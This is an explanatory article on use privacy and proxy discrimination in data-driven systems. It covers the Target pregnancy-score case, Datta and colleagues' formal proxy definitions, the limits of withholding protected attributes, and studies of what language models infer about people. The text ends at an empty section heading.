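# Restricting the use of proxies for protected information in data-driven systems

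## Rules about using information, as distinct from having it

Use privacy is a class of rules about what a data-driven system may do with personal information. Each rule forbids a system from acting on a protected fact about people, such as pregnancy, religion, health or race, or on other data that stand in for that fact, called proxies, unless somebody has judged the particular use acceptable. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "use privacy" and formally defined it, using a shop as its opening example.

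*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that in 2002 two marketers at the American retailer Target asked a newly hired statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. Shopping habits become easier to change around the birth of a child, but every retailer sends parents offers once the birth is on public record, so Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester. Pole began with the store's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and studied how their purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements in the first twenty weeks. Purchases of scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls suggested that delivery was near.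 Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. He scored every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant, most of whom had presumably not told Target.

Some women reacted badly to the first test mailings. Target then began to print ads for diapers next to ads for lawn mowers, and coupons for infant clothes next to coupons for wineglasses, so that the selection looked random. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, declined to say which, and said it complied with all federal and state laws, including those on health information.

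The best-known part of the story is also the least certain. An angry father reportedly took baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter into a store near Minneapolis, then apologised some days later after learning that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation. Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to present the project at a conference in 2010, told Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, that the model very likely had not identified the girl. A critique in the AI Incident Database, *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), adds that maternity coupons mailed at random would eventually produce the same scene, and that one correct prediction does not establish accuracy. The case is therefore decent evidence that a large retailer inferred pregnancy from shopping and acted on the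 inference, but no evidence of how well the inference worked.

The problem with what Target did seems to be that it worked out something a woman had kept to herself and treated her differently because of it. Collection and disclosure don't explain the problem very well. A shop can hardly avoid knowing what it sells, and the women on the registry had offered their due dates freely. In Duhigg's account, the list went from the statistics department to the marketing department, and the only outsider who learned anything was the father, in the episode that may have had nothing to do with the model. Datta and colleagues point out that the concern persists even if nobody explicitly draws the inference. A model that went straight from lotion and zinc to "send the diaper booklet", with no column labelled "pregnant", could pick out the same women.

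*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026), which deals with inference by AI systems, describes a harsher consequence than coupons. A company infers a health condition from a customer's purchase records, and the inference helps to justify refusing a loan or raising an insurance rate. A right to correct errors is little help to the customer, because the records are accurate.

### Collecting, disclosing and using

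Privacy rules can limit the collection, disclosure or use of information. A collection rule limits what an operator may gather or keep, and could bar a shop from asking customers whether they are pregnant. A disclosure rule limits who else may learn the information, and could bar the shop's pharmacy from passing prescriptions to an advertiser. A use rule limits what the operator may do with the information it holds. It could bar the shop from choosing advertisements based on a customer's pregnancy, however the shop learned of it.

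Most attention has gone to limits on collecting and sharing data. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of people's views on the inferences that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) draw about them, describes "data minimization", which means collecting, retaining and transmitting less data, as the dominant response to disclosure threats. But nobody can tell when data is collected what it will later reveal. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advise the White House, made this argument at length in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014). Sensitive facts may be latent in a data set and come to light through a method not yet invented or a merger with another data set. A ban on collecting pregnancy data, for example, doesn't cover lotion purchases, even though they can suggest that a customer is pregnant.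 Individuals also struggle to foresee what a language model can infer from their writing and to reword it to block the inference.

A rule could instead forbid the operator to *know* the fact. It is unclear how a company would comply, because, as PCAST observed, it cannot always "know what it knows" about a customer. Datta and colleagues, citing a 2006 result by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, also hold that no general method can keep facts about individuals from an operator with strong background knowledge while leaving the data useful. In the Target case, for example, someone who has learned from the registry how lotion purchases correlate with pregnancy learns something about any shopper by seeing her receipt. The store could prevent this only by withholding the receipt from that person or distorting it, and a badly distorted receipt would also be useless for refunds and restocking.

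*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, treats inference as something an operator can control. In its example, a borrower gives a lender her name and address, and an AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. Because she did not start that flow of information and could not have refused it, the paper holds that the operator must prevent the inference when it has no purpose for it. It proposes instructing the agent, removing the revealing fields, or adopting a policy that blocks any action based on an attribute the agent has no authority to use. Removing fields works when they are few and dispensable, but a lender probably needs the borrower's name. The policy that blocks actions is already a rule about using information rather than having it.

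Some legal protections also depend on how a company uses information. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects health data, and guidance from the state Attorney General's Office, *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), lists the retailer's pregnancy score, which was derived from purchases of ordinary goods, as an example of what the Act covers. The same purchases fall outside the Act if the shop never processes them to identify anyone's health status. Solove (2024) goes further in the law review article *Data Is What Data Does*, arguing that the law should focus on harm and risk instead of protecting all data that can reveal sensitive matters. Most nonsensitive data can support such inferences, he argues, so a law that protects all of it ends up protecting nearly everything.

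PCAST had similarly concluded ten years earlier that policy should focus more on how data is actually used and less on its collection and analysis. It reasoned that harm occurs when data is used, and that regulating inference alone, without use or publication, may not be feasible. The group behind the report included Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Microsoft's Craig Mundie, who had just published an article advocating the same shift. Both companies had an obvious interest in light rules on collection. That doesn't make the argument about latent facts wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of going beyond the claim that limits on collection are not enough and concluding that they matter less.

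### Why differential privacy answers a different question

Differential privacy, one of the main mathematical guarantees in privacy research, might seem like a solution. It applies to computations over many people's records and requires that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing that depends on that person's participation.

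If Pole had trained his model with differential privacy, no single woman on the registry would have noticeably affected it. But the model could still have learned the link between unscented lotion and pregnancy, because many registrants shared it, and Target could have gone on scoring all its other shoppers. Conversely, a store that publishes the exact amount its best customer spent violates differential privacy without using anyone's pregnancy.

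A conference poster by Datta, Fredrikson, Ko and two colleagues, also titled *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, explains the difference between differential privacy and use privacy in terms of a table with a row for each person and a column for each type of information. Differential privacy ensures that a single row does not affect the output too much, while use privacy ensures the same for a column, such as pregnancy, and for its proxies. The poster adds that many settings may call for both.

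### Simulated ignorance

Because a system cannot be made truly ignorant of protected information, Datta and colleagues require it to "simulate ignorance" by not using the information or its proxies in decisions. The system can comply either by never inferring the information or by inferring it without letting the inference affect its decisions.

A rule that restricts only the use of information is weaker than it may sound. A shop that computed a pregnancy score for every customer and only stored the scores would comply, though a thief could steal them or a later manager could find a use for them. Anyone who thinks the discovery of a pregnancy is itself an injury will want more protection. The authors present limits on use as an addition to limits on collection and disclosure.

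Their definition of use privacy has five parts. The first is a program *p*, which turns data about a person into a decision. The second is a protected information type *Z*, the fact whose use the rule restricts. The third is a population, because associations depend on how people behave and can differ between groups (lotion might be associated with pregnancy among women of thirty and with dry skin among men of seventy). The fourth is a witness *w*, an intermediate computation within the program that is both strongly associated with *Z* in that population and influential on the program's output. The fifth is a normative judgement of whether the witness is acceptable. The program violates use privacy if it contains at least one witness judged unacceptable.

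In the formal definition, the source of that judgement is an oracle. In practice, it is people applying law and ethics, perhaps a company's privacy compliance team. They might bar health information and its proxies from credit decisions but make an exception for income, which bears directly on whether someone can repay.

In the Target case, the program is whatever decides who receives the baby booklet, *Z* is pregnancy, the population is the store's regular female shoppers, and the witness is the score built from about 25 products. Software can search for the witness, but under the definition people must judge whether a shop may use such a score to choose who gets its coupons.

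### Models as programs

The definition is about programs, and Target's statistical model is close to one. A model is a function from facts about a person, called features, to an output such as "send" or "don't send". Training picks the function by fitting it to past examples. After training, the model is a fixed set of calculations that can be written out as a program.

A decision tree is a model made of nested questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a final output. For example, if a customer bought prenatal vitamins, the output is to send her the booklet. If she didn't, the next question is whether she bought scent-free lotion. An intermediate computation in a tree can be a single question or a whole branch.

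A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An invented example, in which each feature is 1 if she bought the item and 0 if she didn't:

score = 2 × lotion + 3 × zinc − 4 × wine

The shop sends the booklet if the score is above 4. A shopper with lotion and zinc in her basket scores 5 and receives it. If she adds a bottle of wine, she scores 1 and doesn't receive it. The partial sum 2 × lotion + 3 × zinc is an intermediate computation and a candidate for a proxy. Neural networks also fit the scheme in theory, though Datta and colleagues warned that the programs would be prohibitively large.

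To look for witnesses, an auditor needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read the program. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, either by choosing inputs and observing the outputs or by studying records of past decisions. Earlier methods for detecting the use of protected information needed only black-box access. The 2017 definition requires white-box access because two programs can show equally little association between pregnancy and their outputs while only one of them computes a stand-in for pregnancy along the way. The method also requires the operator to hand over the model and accurate data and not try to evade the audit, so it suits an internal auditor or a regulator with the power to demand access better than an outside investigator facing a hostile company.

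A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), applies the same mathematics to discrimination instead of privacy. The example becomes a bank using zip codes as a proxy for race, rather than a retailer using purchases as a proxy for pregnancy. The definition is almost identical, with "protected class" replacing "protected information type", but the grounds for the normative judgement differ. In American discrimination law, for instance, business necessity can excuse a proxy that would otherwise be prohibited.

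## Why withholding an attribute does not stop a system from acting on it

Computer scientists call leaving a protected fact out of a system's data "fairness through unawareness", and few of them think it is enough to keep the system from using that fact. A bank takes this approach when it deletes the race column before training a lending model, as does a shop that never asks its customers whether they are pregnant. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) attribute the approach's failure to redundant encoding, which means that other parts of the data also record the protected fact, often in pieces. For example, a first name or a browsing history can give away gender, and in a segregated city a zip code reveals a good deal about race.

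Redundant encoding can do harm because training, which adjusts a model to predict an outcome as accurately as possible, pushes the model to exploit it. If the protected attribute helps to predict the outcome, so does anything that helps to infer the attribute. The model can therefore learn to use proxies without anyone intending or noticing it.

### A model that never sees the protected fact

Suppose that half of a shop's customers are pregnant, and let Z be 1 for a pregnant customer and 0 for anyone else. The shop wants to predict Y, a measure of how strongly each customer will respond to a baby booklet. Y equals Z plus random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to lotion purchases. The shop also records X, which is 1 if the customer bought unscented lotion and 0 otherwise. 90% of pregnant customers bought the lotion, as did 10% of the others, so X equals Z for 90% of customers.

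A model that has Z predicts 1 for pregnant customers and 0 for the rest, a gap of 1. A model without Z can use only X, whether the customer bought lotion. Its best prediction for lotion buyers is their average outcome, 0.9, because 90% of them are pregnant. For everyone else it is 0.1. The model therefore learns a gap of 0.8 between X = 1 and X = 0.

The gap between pregnant and non-pregnant customers is smaller, because some people in each group have the "wrong" value of X:

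- average prediction for pregnant customers: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- average prediction for the others: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The difference is 0.64, so withholding Z removed only about a third of the original gap. More generally, if X agrees with Z with probability *a*, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2*a* − 1)². This fraction is 0.96 at 99% agreement and 0.04 at 60% agreement, so withholding an attribute is less effective the more closely the remaining data reflect it.

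Ordinary training methods will find this solution because it lowers the model's error, though some methods are designed to avoid it. A model that did not use lotion would have to predict 0.5 for everyone, and its average squared error would be 0.25 plus the unavoidable noise. Using lotion reduces the 0.25 to 0.09.

A model that had Z would give lotion no weight, since lotion does not help predict the outcome once pregnancy is known. In this example, the model uses lotion *because* the shop withheld Z. Tschantz (2022) calls this relationship "substituting" in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of competing definitions.

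### How weak signals combine

Few single purchases are as informative as the lotion in the example, but a model can combine them. Take three features that each agree with Z 80% of the time and are independent given Z, meaning that among pregnant customers, buying one product makes buying another neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among everyone else. A majority vote of the three is right if all three agree with Z, or if exactly two do:

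0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote recovers Z 89.6% of the time, almost as often as the lotion did. A model fitted to all three features can do slightly better than a vote, because three features that agree are stronger evidence than a two-to-one split. It would keep 0.66 of the original gap between the groups, compared with 0.36 for a model fitted to only one feature.

With more features, each one can be a weaker predictor of Z. Target's pregnancy score used about 25 products. If 25 features each agreed with Z 60% of the time, again independently, their majority would be right about 85% of the time. Real purchases are correlated, so these figures are optimistic. If three features are copies of one another, the second and third add nothing.

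Columns can also reveal something in combination that none of them reveals alone. Suppose A and B are separate fair coin flips, and Z is 1 whenever they match and 0 otherwise. Neither flip alone helps predict Z, but together they determine it. Someone who checked the columns one at a time and deleted any that predicted Z would keep both A and B.

Deleting suspicious columns has other limits. Researchers found a proxy spread across 58 inputs of a linear model. In a model trained on the widely used Adult data set, a new proxy appeared after they dropped a feature.

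### How much real data sets give away

Ceccon and colleagues measured redundant encoding in several standard data sets by training a classifier to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for gender was 0.93 in Adult, a set of American census records used for predicting income, and 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays. Race was much harder to guess in Folktables, another census data set, where the score was 0.68.

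They then tested what this does to a model trained on biased records. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's true favourable labels, such as high income, to unfavourable ones. They then compared how often the model recognised truly favourable cases in each group, using unaltered test data. With every such label changed, the gap between men and women in Adult grew from 0.08 to 0.55, while the racial gap in Folktables grew only from 0.05 to 0.09. None of the models had the protected attribute. In Adult, the other features were enough for the model to distinguish women and rate them lower. In Folktables they weren't, and the bad labels lowered the model's recognition of favourable cases in both groups.

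The comparison is rough because women make up about a third of Adult, while the disadvantaged group makes up only a ninth of Folktables, so Folktables had fewer biased labels to learn from. But the same pattern appeared within Adult, where the biased labels did less damage as the researchers removed the features most correlated with gender one by one.

### Deliberate, accidental and learned proxies

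A company can choose a proxy deliberately. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes "masking", in which an employer that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity selects by postcode to hide what it is doing. With more data, the employer could find a proxy that is harder to recognise. In the paper's hypothetical example, 90% of the people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A rule excluding everyone who meets those three criteria would mostly exclude people with dark skin without referring to skin colour.

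Other proxies arise by accident, when someone picks a criterion for an unrelated reason and it happens to correlate with a protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, traffic jams will make them late more often, and the criterion will count against them even if they are better at the job.

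Nobody chooses a learned proxy; training gives weight to lotion purchases because they indicate pregnancy, which predicts the outcome. Tschantz calls this "capacity induced" use, because the model uses the feature for its capacity to stand in for something else. One way to distinguish such use from an accidental association is to ask what would happen if the link with the protected fact disappeared. If pregnant women stopped buying more lotion than other people, a newly trained model would give lotion no weight. By contrast, the employer would still care about lateness wherever immigrants lived.

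Many features probably carry both information relevant to a decision and information about a protected attribute. Income, for instance, is relevant to repaying a loan but also associated with race, and a lending model could give it weight for both reasons. How a proxy got into a system matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't affect whether the system contains proxy use. That depends only on whether the proxy is associated with the protected attribute and influences the system's output.

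### Audiences and rankings without the protected fields

A lawsuit against Facebook led to an unusually direct test of withholding attributes in a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, called the source audience, and found other users who resembled them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing advertisements. Under a settlement reached in March 2019, Facebook introduced a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and employment advertisements. The new tool ignored several profile fields, including age, gender, religious views, political views and zip code.

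Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools using lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, each list with a known share of men. They gave every list to both tools and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the tool that ignored gender. For an all-male list, the shares of men were more than 99% and more than 95%, respectively. Lists restricted to one age range also produced similar skews with both tools.

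Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, and Facebook's own estimates of audience size. They built audiences from 10,000 Black voters and estimated what share of two much larger lists of equal size, one of Black voters and one of white voters, fell inside each audience.

| Audience built from 10,000 Black voters | Share of larger Black list included | Share of larger white list included |
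|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |

Removing the fields did not reduce the skew in this pair of audiences, although the skew was slightly smaller across 20 repetitions with different voters. The estimates cover only people on the voter lists, and the race of most people in each audience was unknown.

A list made up entirely of women is an extreme test, because gender is the main thing its members have in common and a tool for finding similar people will tend to reproduce it. The researchers also simulated a more ordinary use, in which an employer wants more people like its current staff. To build a source list of Facebook's own employees, they generated over 12 million possible company email addresses. They then ran a generic job advertisement to the Special Ad audience built from that list. Men made up 88% of those who saw it, compared with 54% when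 the source was a set of random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

Skew can also appear when nobody supplies a skewed list. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to pick 10 posts from each batch of 100. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 Twitter users who gave their age, race and other characteristics in a survey. When the models had only the text of the posts, the share of users aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The share of Black users was between 1.6 and 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps. Then adding the users' demographic details changed comparatively little.

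At least part of the age effect seems to come from topic acting as an accidental proxy. All three models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. But adjusting for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the typical demographic effect by only about a third. The rest could come from features of language that the researchers did not measure or from the models inferring who the author was, and the experiment cannot separate these. It is good evidence that ranking without demographic data is not neutral, but weaker evidence that the models act on an inferred identity.

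### What language models infer from ordinary text

A language model's ability to recognise an author's characteristics seems to depend heavily on how much text it has. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from podcast transcripts if two speakers were of the same sex, age group or accent. When the speakers came from different episodes and the model had about 200 words from one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 37.7% for sex, where guessing would give 50%. It did somewhat better than chance on accent and close to chance on age. Bad labels may partly explain the age result, because software had estimated the speakers' ages from their voices, and human listeners agreed with it in only 64% of a sample.

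Months or years of writing reveal far more. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the comment histories of 208 Reddit users, averaging about 450 comments each, after removing comments that directly stated the user's age or sex. Asked to profile a user from their history, GPT-4o was right about age and sex 92.1% of the time (an age range counted as right if it contained the true age). The paper's own method was less accurate, at 84.6%, but it recorded which comments it based each guess on, typically about 3% of the history. Given only those comments, a model was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. A few comments therefore provided much of the evidence, but the others probably added a good deal.

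*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can infer personal attributes even when people don't state them explicitly. The study used SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models generated for invented users with assigned characteristics. Software that searches for explicit personal details got the user's age right in 21.2% of cases. Four cooperating agents running on GPT-5 got age right in 84.8% of cases, income in 78.9% and sex in 95.7%. Because the comments were synthetic, real people's attributes may be harder to infer.

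Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users described their own demographics. They then used Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model that newer ones have long surpassed, to infer each user's characteristics. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and compared the result with always guessing the most common answer.

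| Characteristic | Llama 3.3 (F1) | Most common answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Country was partly easy to guess because many of the Brazilians used Portuguese. The model mistook nearly half of the women for men, often because they had asked about programming or finance. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. A system that acted on these guesses would treat a woman who writes software as a man, and withholding her gender would not prevent this. The lotion example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one in ten pregnant customers gets the prediction meant for everyone else.

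All of these tests measure what a model can infer when asked. A model that screens job applicants may be able to infer their sex without the inference affecting its choices, so showing an effect requires a different kind of test.

### Reasons to withhold it anyway

Withholding an attribute does stop a system from using it directly, and some systems have used protected attributes directly. In the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to sort applications as human selectors had in earlier years. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program gave negative weight to being female and to being non-Caucasian. A rule against using either attribute would have prohibited these weights, and anyone who read the program could have checked whether it complied. Pagan and colleagues also consider withholding important for preventing direct discrimination, despite their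 own results.

Withholding an attribute usually reduces its indirect use as well, though sometimes only slightly. The gap in the lotion example fell by about a third, and the all-female audience on Facebook became about five percentage points less female. When the other data predict the attribute poorly, as with race in Folktables, the reduction can be much larger. In such cases, withholding the attribute also reduces accuracy only slightly if the attribute has little to do with the outcome.

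Proxies are hard to detect without data on the protected attribute. An auditor cannot calculate how strongly lotion purchases are associated with pregnancy without a record of who was pregnant. Sapiezynski and colleagues could study race on Facebook only because North Carolina publishes the race of its voters. It therefore makes sense to withhold the attribute from the decision-making model but give it to auditors, at least for a sample of people. Somebody must then collect and protect information that a strict collection rule would prevent the company from holding.

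## When one quantity counts as a proxy for another

An auditor who knows which customers are pregnant still needs a rule for which other data count as a proxy for pregnancy. Almost everything a shop records will be slightly associated with pregnancy, so a rule that counts weak associations would reject nearly every model. If the rule counts only very strong associations, it might allow the use of lotion purchases that match pregnancy nine times in ten.

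Datta and colleagues start with the strictest case. A quantity X is a "perfect proxy" for the protected information type Z if each determines the other. Formally, there must be a function *f* that turns X into Z and a function *g* that turns Z into X, and both must be right with probability 1 in the population:

Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(g(Z) = X) = 1

The functions *f* and *g* allow X to be a perfect proxy for Z even when the two use different labels. Suppose Z is 1 for every pregnant customer and 0 for everyone else, and a database has a column with the 0s and 1s swapped. Anyone can recover Z by swapping them back, so the column is a perfect proxy. A simpler definition that required X to equal Z would exclude this column, because the two values differ for every customer.

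The definition also requires Z to determine X, which isolates the part of the data that corresponds to the protected fact. If the final digit of a zip code matched race exactly, that digit would be a perfect proxy for race. The whole zip code would not be, even though it would reveal race, because race would not determine the other digits.

In statistics, "proxy" often means something that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe, as when an employer treats a high-school diploma as a sign of competence. In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues don't require the quantity to be hard to observe. Under their definition, a zip code can be a proxy for race even if a bank already knows every applicant's race.

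### Measuring an imperfect proxy

Perfect proxies are rare in real data, so the authors also needed a measure of how close a quantity comes to being one. They built it from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. A number drawn from 1 to 20, with every number equally likely, has an entropy of log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.32.

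The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known. The joint entropy H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure of association is

d(X,Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

If X and Z determine each other, knowing one leaves no uncertainty about the other, and *d* is 1. If they are independent, knowing one doesn't reduce uncertainty about the other, so the two conditional entropies add up to the joint entropy and *d* is 0. Datta and colleagues call this measure normalised mutual information, a name also used for other formulas. They call X an ε-proxy for Z if *d* is at least ε.

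In the lotion example, half of the customers are pregnant and lotion purchases match pregnancy for 90% of them. The calculation runs as follows:

- Once the shop knows whether a customer bought lotion, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether she is pregnant, so H(Z|X) = 0.47.
- The example is symmetric, so H(X|Z) is also 0.47.
- The joint entropy is 1 bit for pregnancy plus the 0.47 bits that remain about lotion, or 1.47.
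- d = 1 − 0.94/1.47, which is about 0.36.

This score is low for a purchase that predicts correctly nine times in ten. For two such evenly split variables, agreement of 99% gives a *d* of 0.85, agreement of 80% gives 0.16, and agreement of 60% gives only 0.01. Someone who set ε at 0.5 because it sounded moderate would not count the lotion purchase as a proxy.

Datta and colleagues treat ε as a normative choice that balances privacy against the model's usefulness. The mathematics does not determine its value. In one of their experiments, they describe a part of a model that met a threshold of 0.1 as a relatively strong case. Two evenly split variables reach 0.1 when they agree about 75% of the time.

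### The locker number

Tschantz tests the two-way requirement using the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The room a person uses is a perfect proxy for sex. Knowing a person's locker number is enough to determine the room, and therefore the person's sex, but knowing their sex is not enough to determine the locker number, because each room has many lockers.

Suppose each room has ten equally popular lockers and half of the gym's users are women. Knowing the locker removes all uncertainty about sex, but knowing sex leaves log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty about the locker. The joint entropy is 4.32 bits, so *d* is 1 − 3.32/4.32, or about 0.23. The locker number therefore scores lower than the lotion, even though the locker number always predicts sex correctly and the lotion predicts pregnancy incorrectly for one customer in ten.

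Tschantz finds this counterintuitive because a proxy is meant to predict the protected fact, not the reverse. Datta and colleagues replied that the locker number is not itself the proxy but can be used to compute one. A program that works out the room from the number contains an intermediate computation that matches sex exactly and so scores 1.

Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions mainly because a one-way rule would catch harmless uses of data. Suppose each of a shop's customers buys one of four equally popular products. Only pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and only the others buy alcohol or camping gear. The shop advertises to everyone who bought vitamins or camping gear. The purchase reveals with certainty whether a customer is pregnant, but the advertisement reaches half of the pregnant customers and half of the others. Under a one-way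 rule, the purchase would be a proxy that influences who sees the advertisement, and the shop would be guilty of using pregnancy. Datta and colleagues add that one can expect to predict any protected class from enough inputs taken together. A ban on one-way predictors would therefore rule out most learned models.

The argument is strong for perfect proxies but weaker for the graded measure. In the four-product example, *d* between the purchase and pregnancy is 0.5, well above the score of the ordinary lotion purchase. An auditor whose threshold was low enough to flag the lotion purchase would also flag the harmless advertisement. The score falls only slowly as the data become more detailed. With *n* lockers in each room, the score is 1/(1 + log₂ *n*), so each room would need more than 512 lockers for it to fall below 0.1.

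The reply about the locker room also depends on the program having a step that computes the room. A learned model might instead give each locker its own weight, from 1.01 to 1.10 for the women's lockers and from 0.01 to 0.10 for the men's. In practice, such a model treats people according to sex. But the weight takes 20 different values, one for each locker, so it is a relabelling of the locker number and again scores 0.23. Because the measure ignores labels, it also ignores how far apart the values are. An auditor could round the weights before measuring them, but would have to think of doing so.

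### Correlation and its refinements

Many researchers use a simpler definition. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, define proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. This definition is easy to apply and doesn't require access to a model. Some of the same researchers who wrote the 2017 papers later used squared correlation to measure association in linear models.

Nearly any two interesting facts about people correlate at least weakly. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor with enough measures and enough subsets of the data can accuse almost any feature of being a proxy. Requiring a minimum strength of correlation would flag fewer features, but it wouldn't distinguish those that matter because of the protected information from those that matter for other reasons.

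A definition from econometrics is meant to make that separation. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats proxy discrimination as a special case of omitted-variable bias, which arises when a model lacks a relevant variable and attributes its effect to a correlated one. An auditor tests for it by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute and comparing the weights of the other features. In the lotion example, the weight on lotion falls from 0.8 to 0 when pregnancy is included, so lotion was only a proxy for it. Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a rule that treats such a shift as evidence of possible unfair discrimination.

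This test can give odd results when two features predict equally well. Tschantz considers two identical features that both match the outcome exactly. Ridge regression, which tends to share weight among correlated features, gives either feature a weight of 1 when used alone and 0.5 when both are used. If an auditor calls one of them protected, the other looks like a proxy because its weight drops when the protected feature is included. Swapping their roles gives the same result, so only outside knowledge can show which feature is a proxy for the other.

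### Proxies as effects of the protected attribute

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy by its causal relation to the protected attribute instead of by statistical association. They use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Any variable that can be reached by following arrows from the protected attribute is its descendant, and a proxy is a descendant "that we choose to label as a proxy". In practice, they expect a proxy to be clearly observable, to be significantly correlated with the attribute, and to be something that should not affect the prediction.

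Researchers choose to work with proxies partly for practical reasons. Nobody can run an experiment that changes a person's race, and it is hard even to say what such a change would mean. Changing the name on an application is much easier, and researchers can define and remove the influence of a proxy such as a name on the prediction.

However, a good predictor of something need not be an effect of it. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and therefore asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts, an approach he attributes to Walmart. Good health causes both the willingness and low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other. The question is therefore not a proxy under the causal definition, even though the employer seems to ask it only as a stand-in for expected costs.

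The causal definition also requires a graph, which data alone usually can't supply because several different graphs can produce the same data. Datta and colleagues mention that their approach, unlike that of Kilbertus and colleagues, doesn't need one. Kilbertus and colleagues also make the normative judgement when they label something a proxy, whereas Datta and colleagues first find the proxies and then ask people which uses are acceptable.

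### Proxy capacity

Tschantz calls the associative part of the idea "capacity", meaning how accurately a feature can recreate the protected attribute. He treats it as a matter of degree and doesn't require prediction in both directions, so the locker number has full capacity for sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts the term to analyse direct discrimination in EU law, where the question is whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic.

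A combination of features can have the capacity to predict a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and then became mixed. Attendance becomes a weaker predictor of sex as more women graduate, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man. To find such combinations, they suggest training a model to predict the protected characteristic from the suspect features. This model should be the same type as the one being audited, so that it can detect the same kinds of relationship.

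The type of model matters because a model may be unable to use information in its inputs. In one of Tschantz's examples, the protected attribute is the product of two numbers that the model receives. A model that can multiply them can recover the attribute exactly, but a linear model would struggle because it can only add weighted inputs. How well a feature predicts the protected attribute also depends on which other features are available. The language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better once their country of residence is known. One could call language the proxy, or language and country together, and Tschantz finds no clear reason to prefer either.

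### A gene that predicts both race and disease

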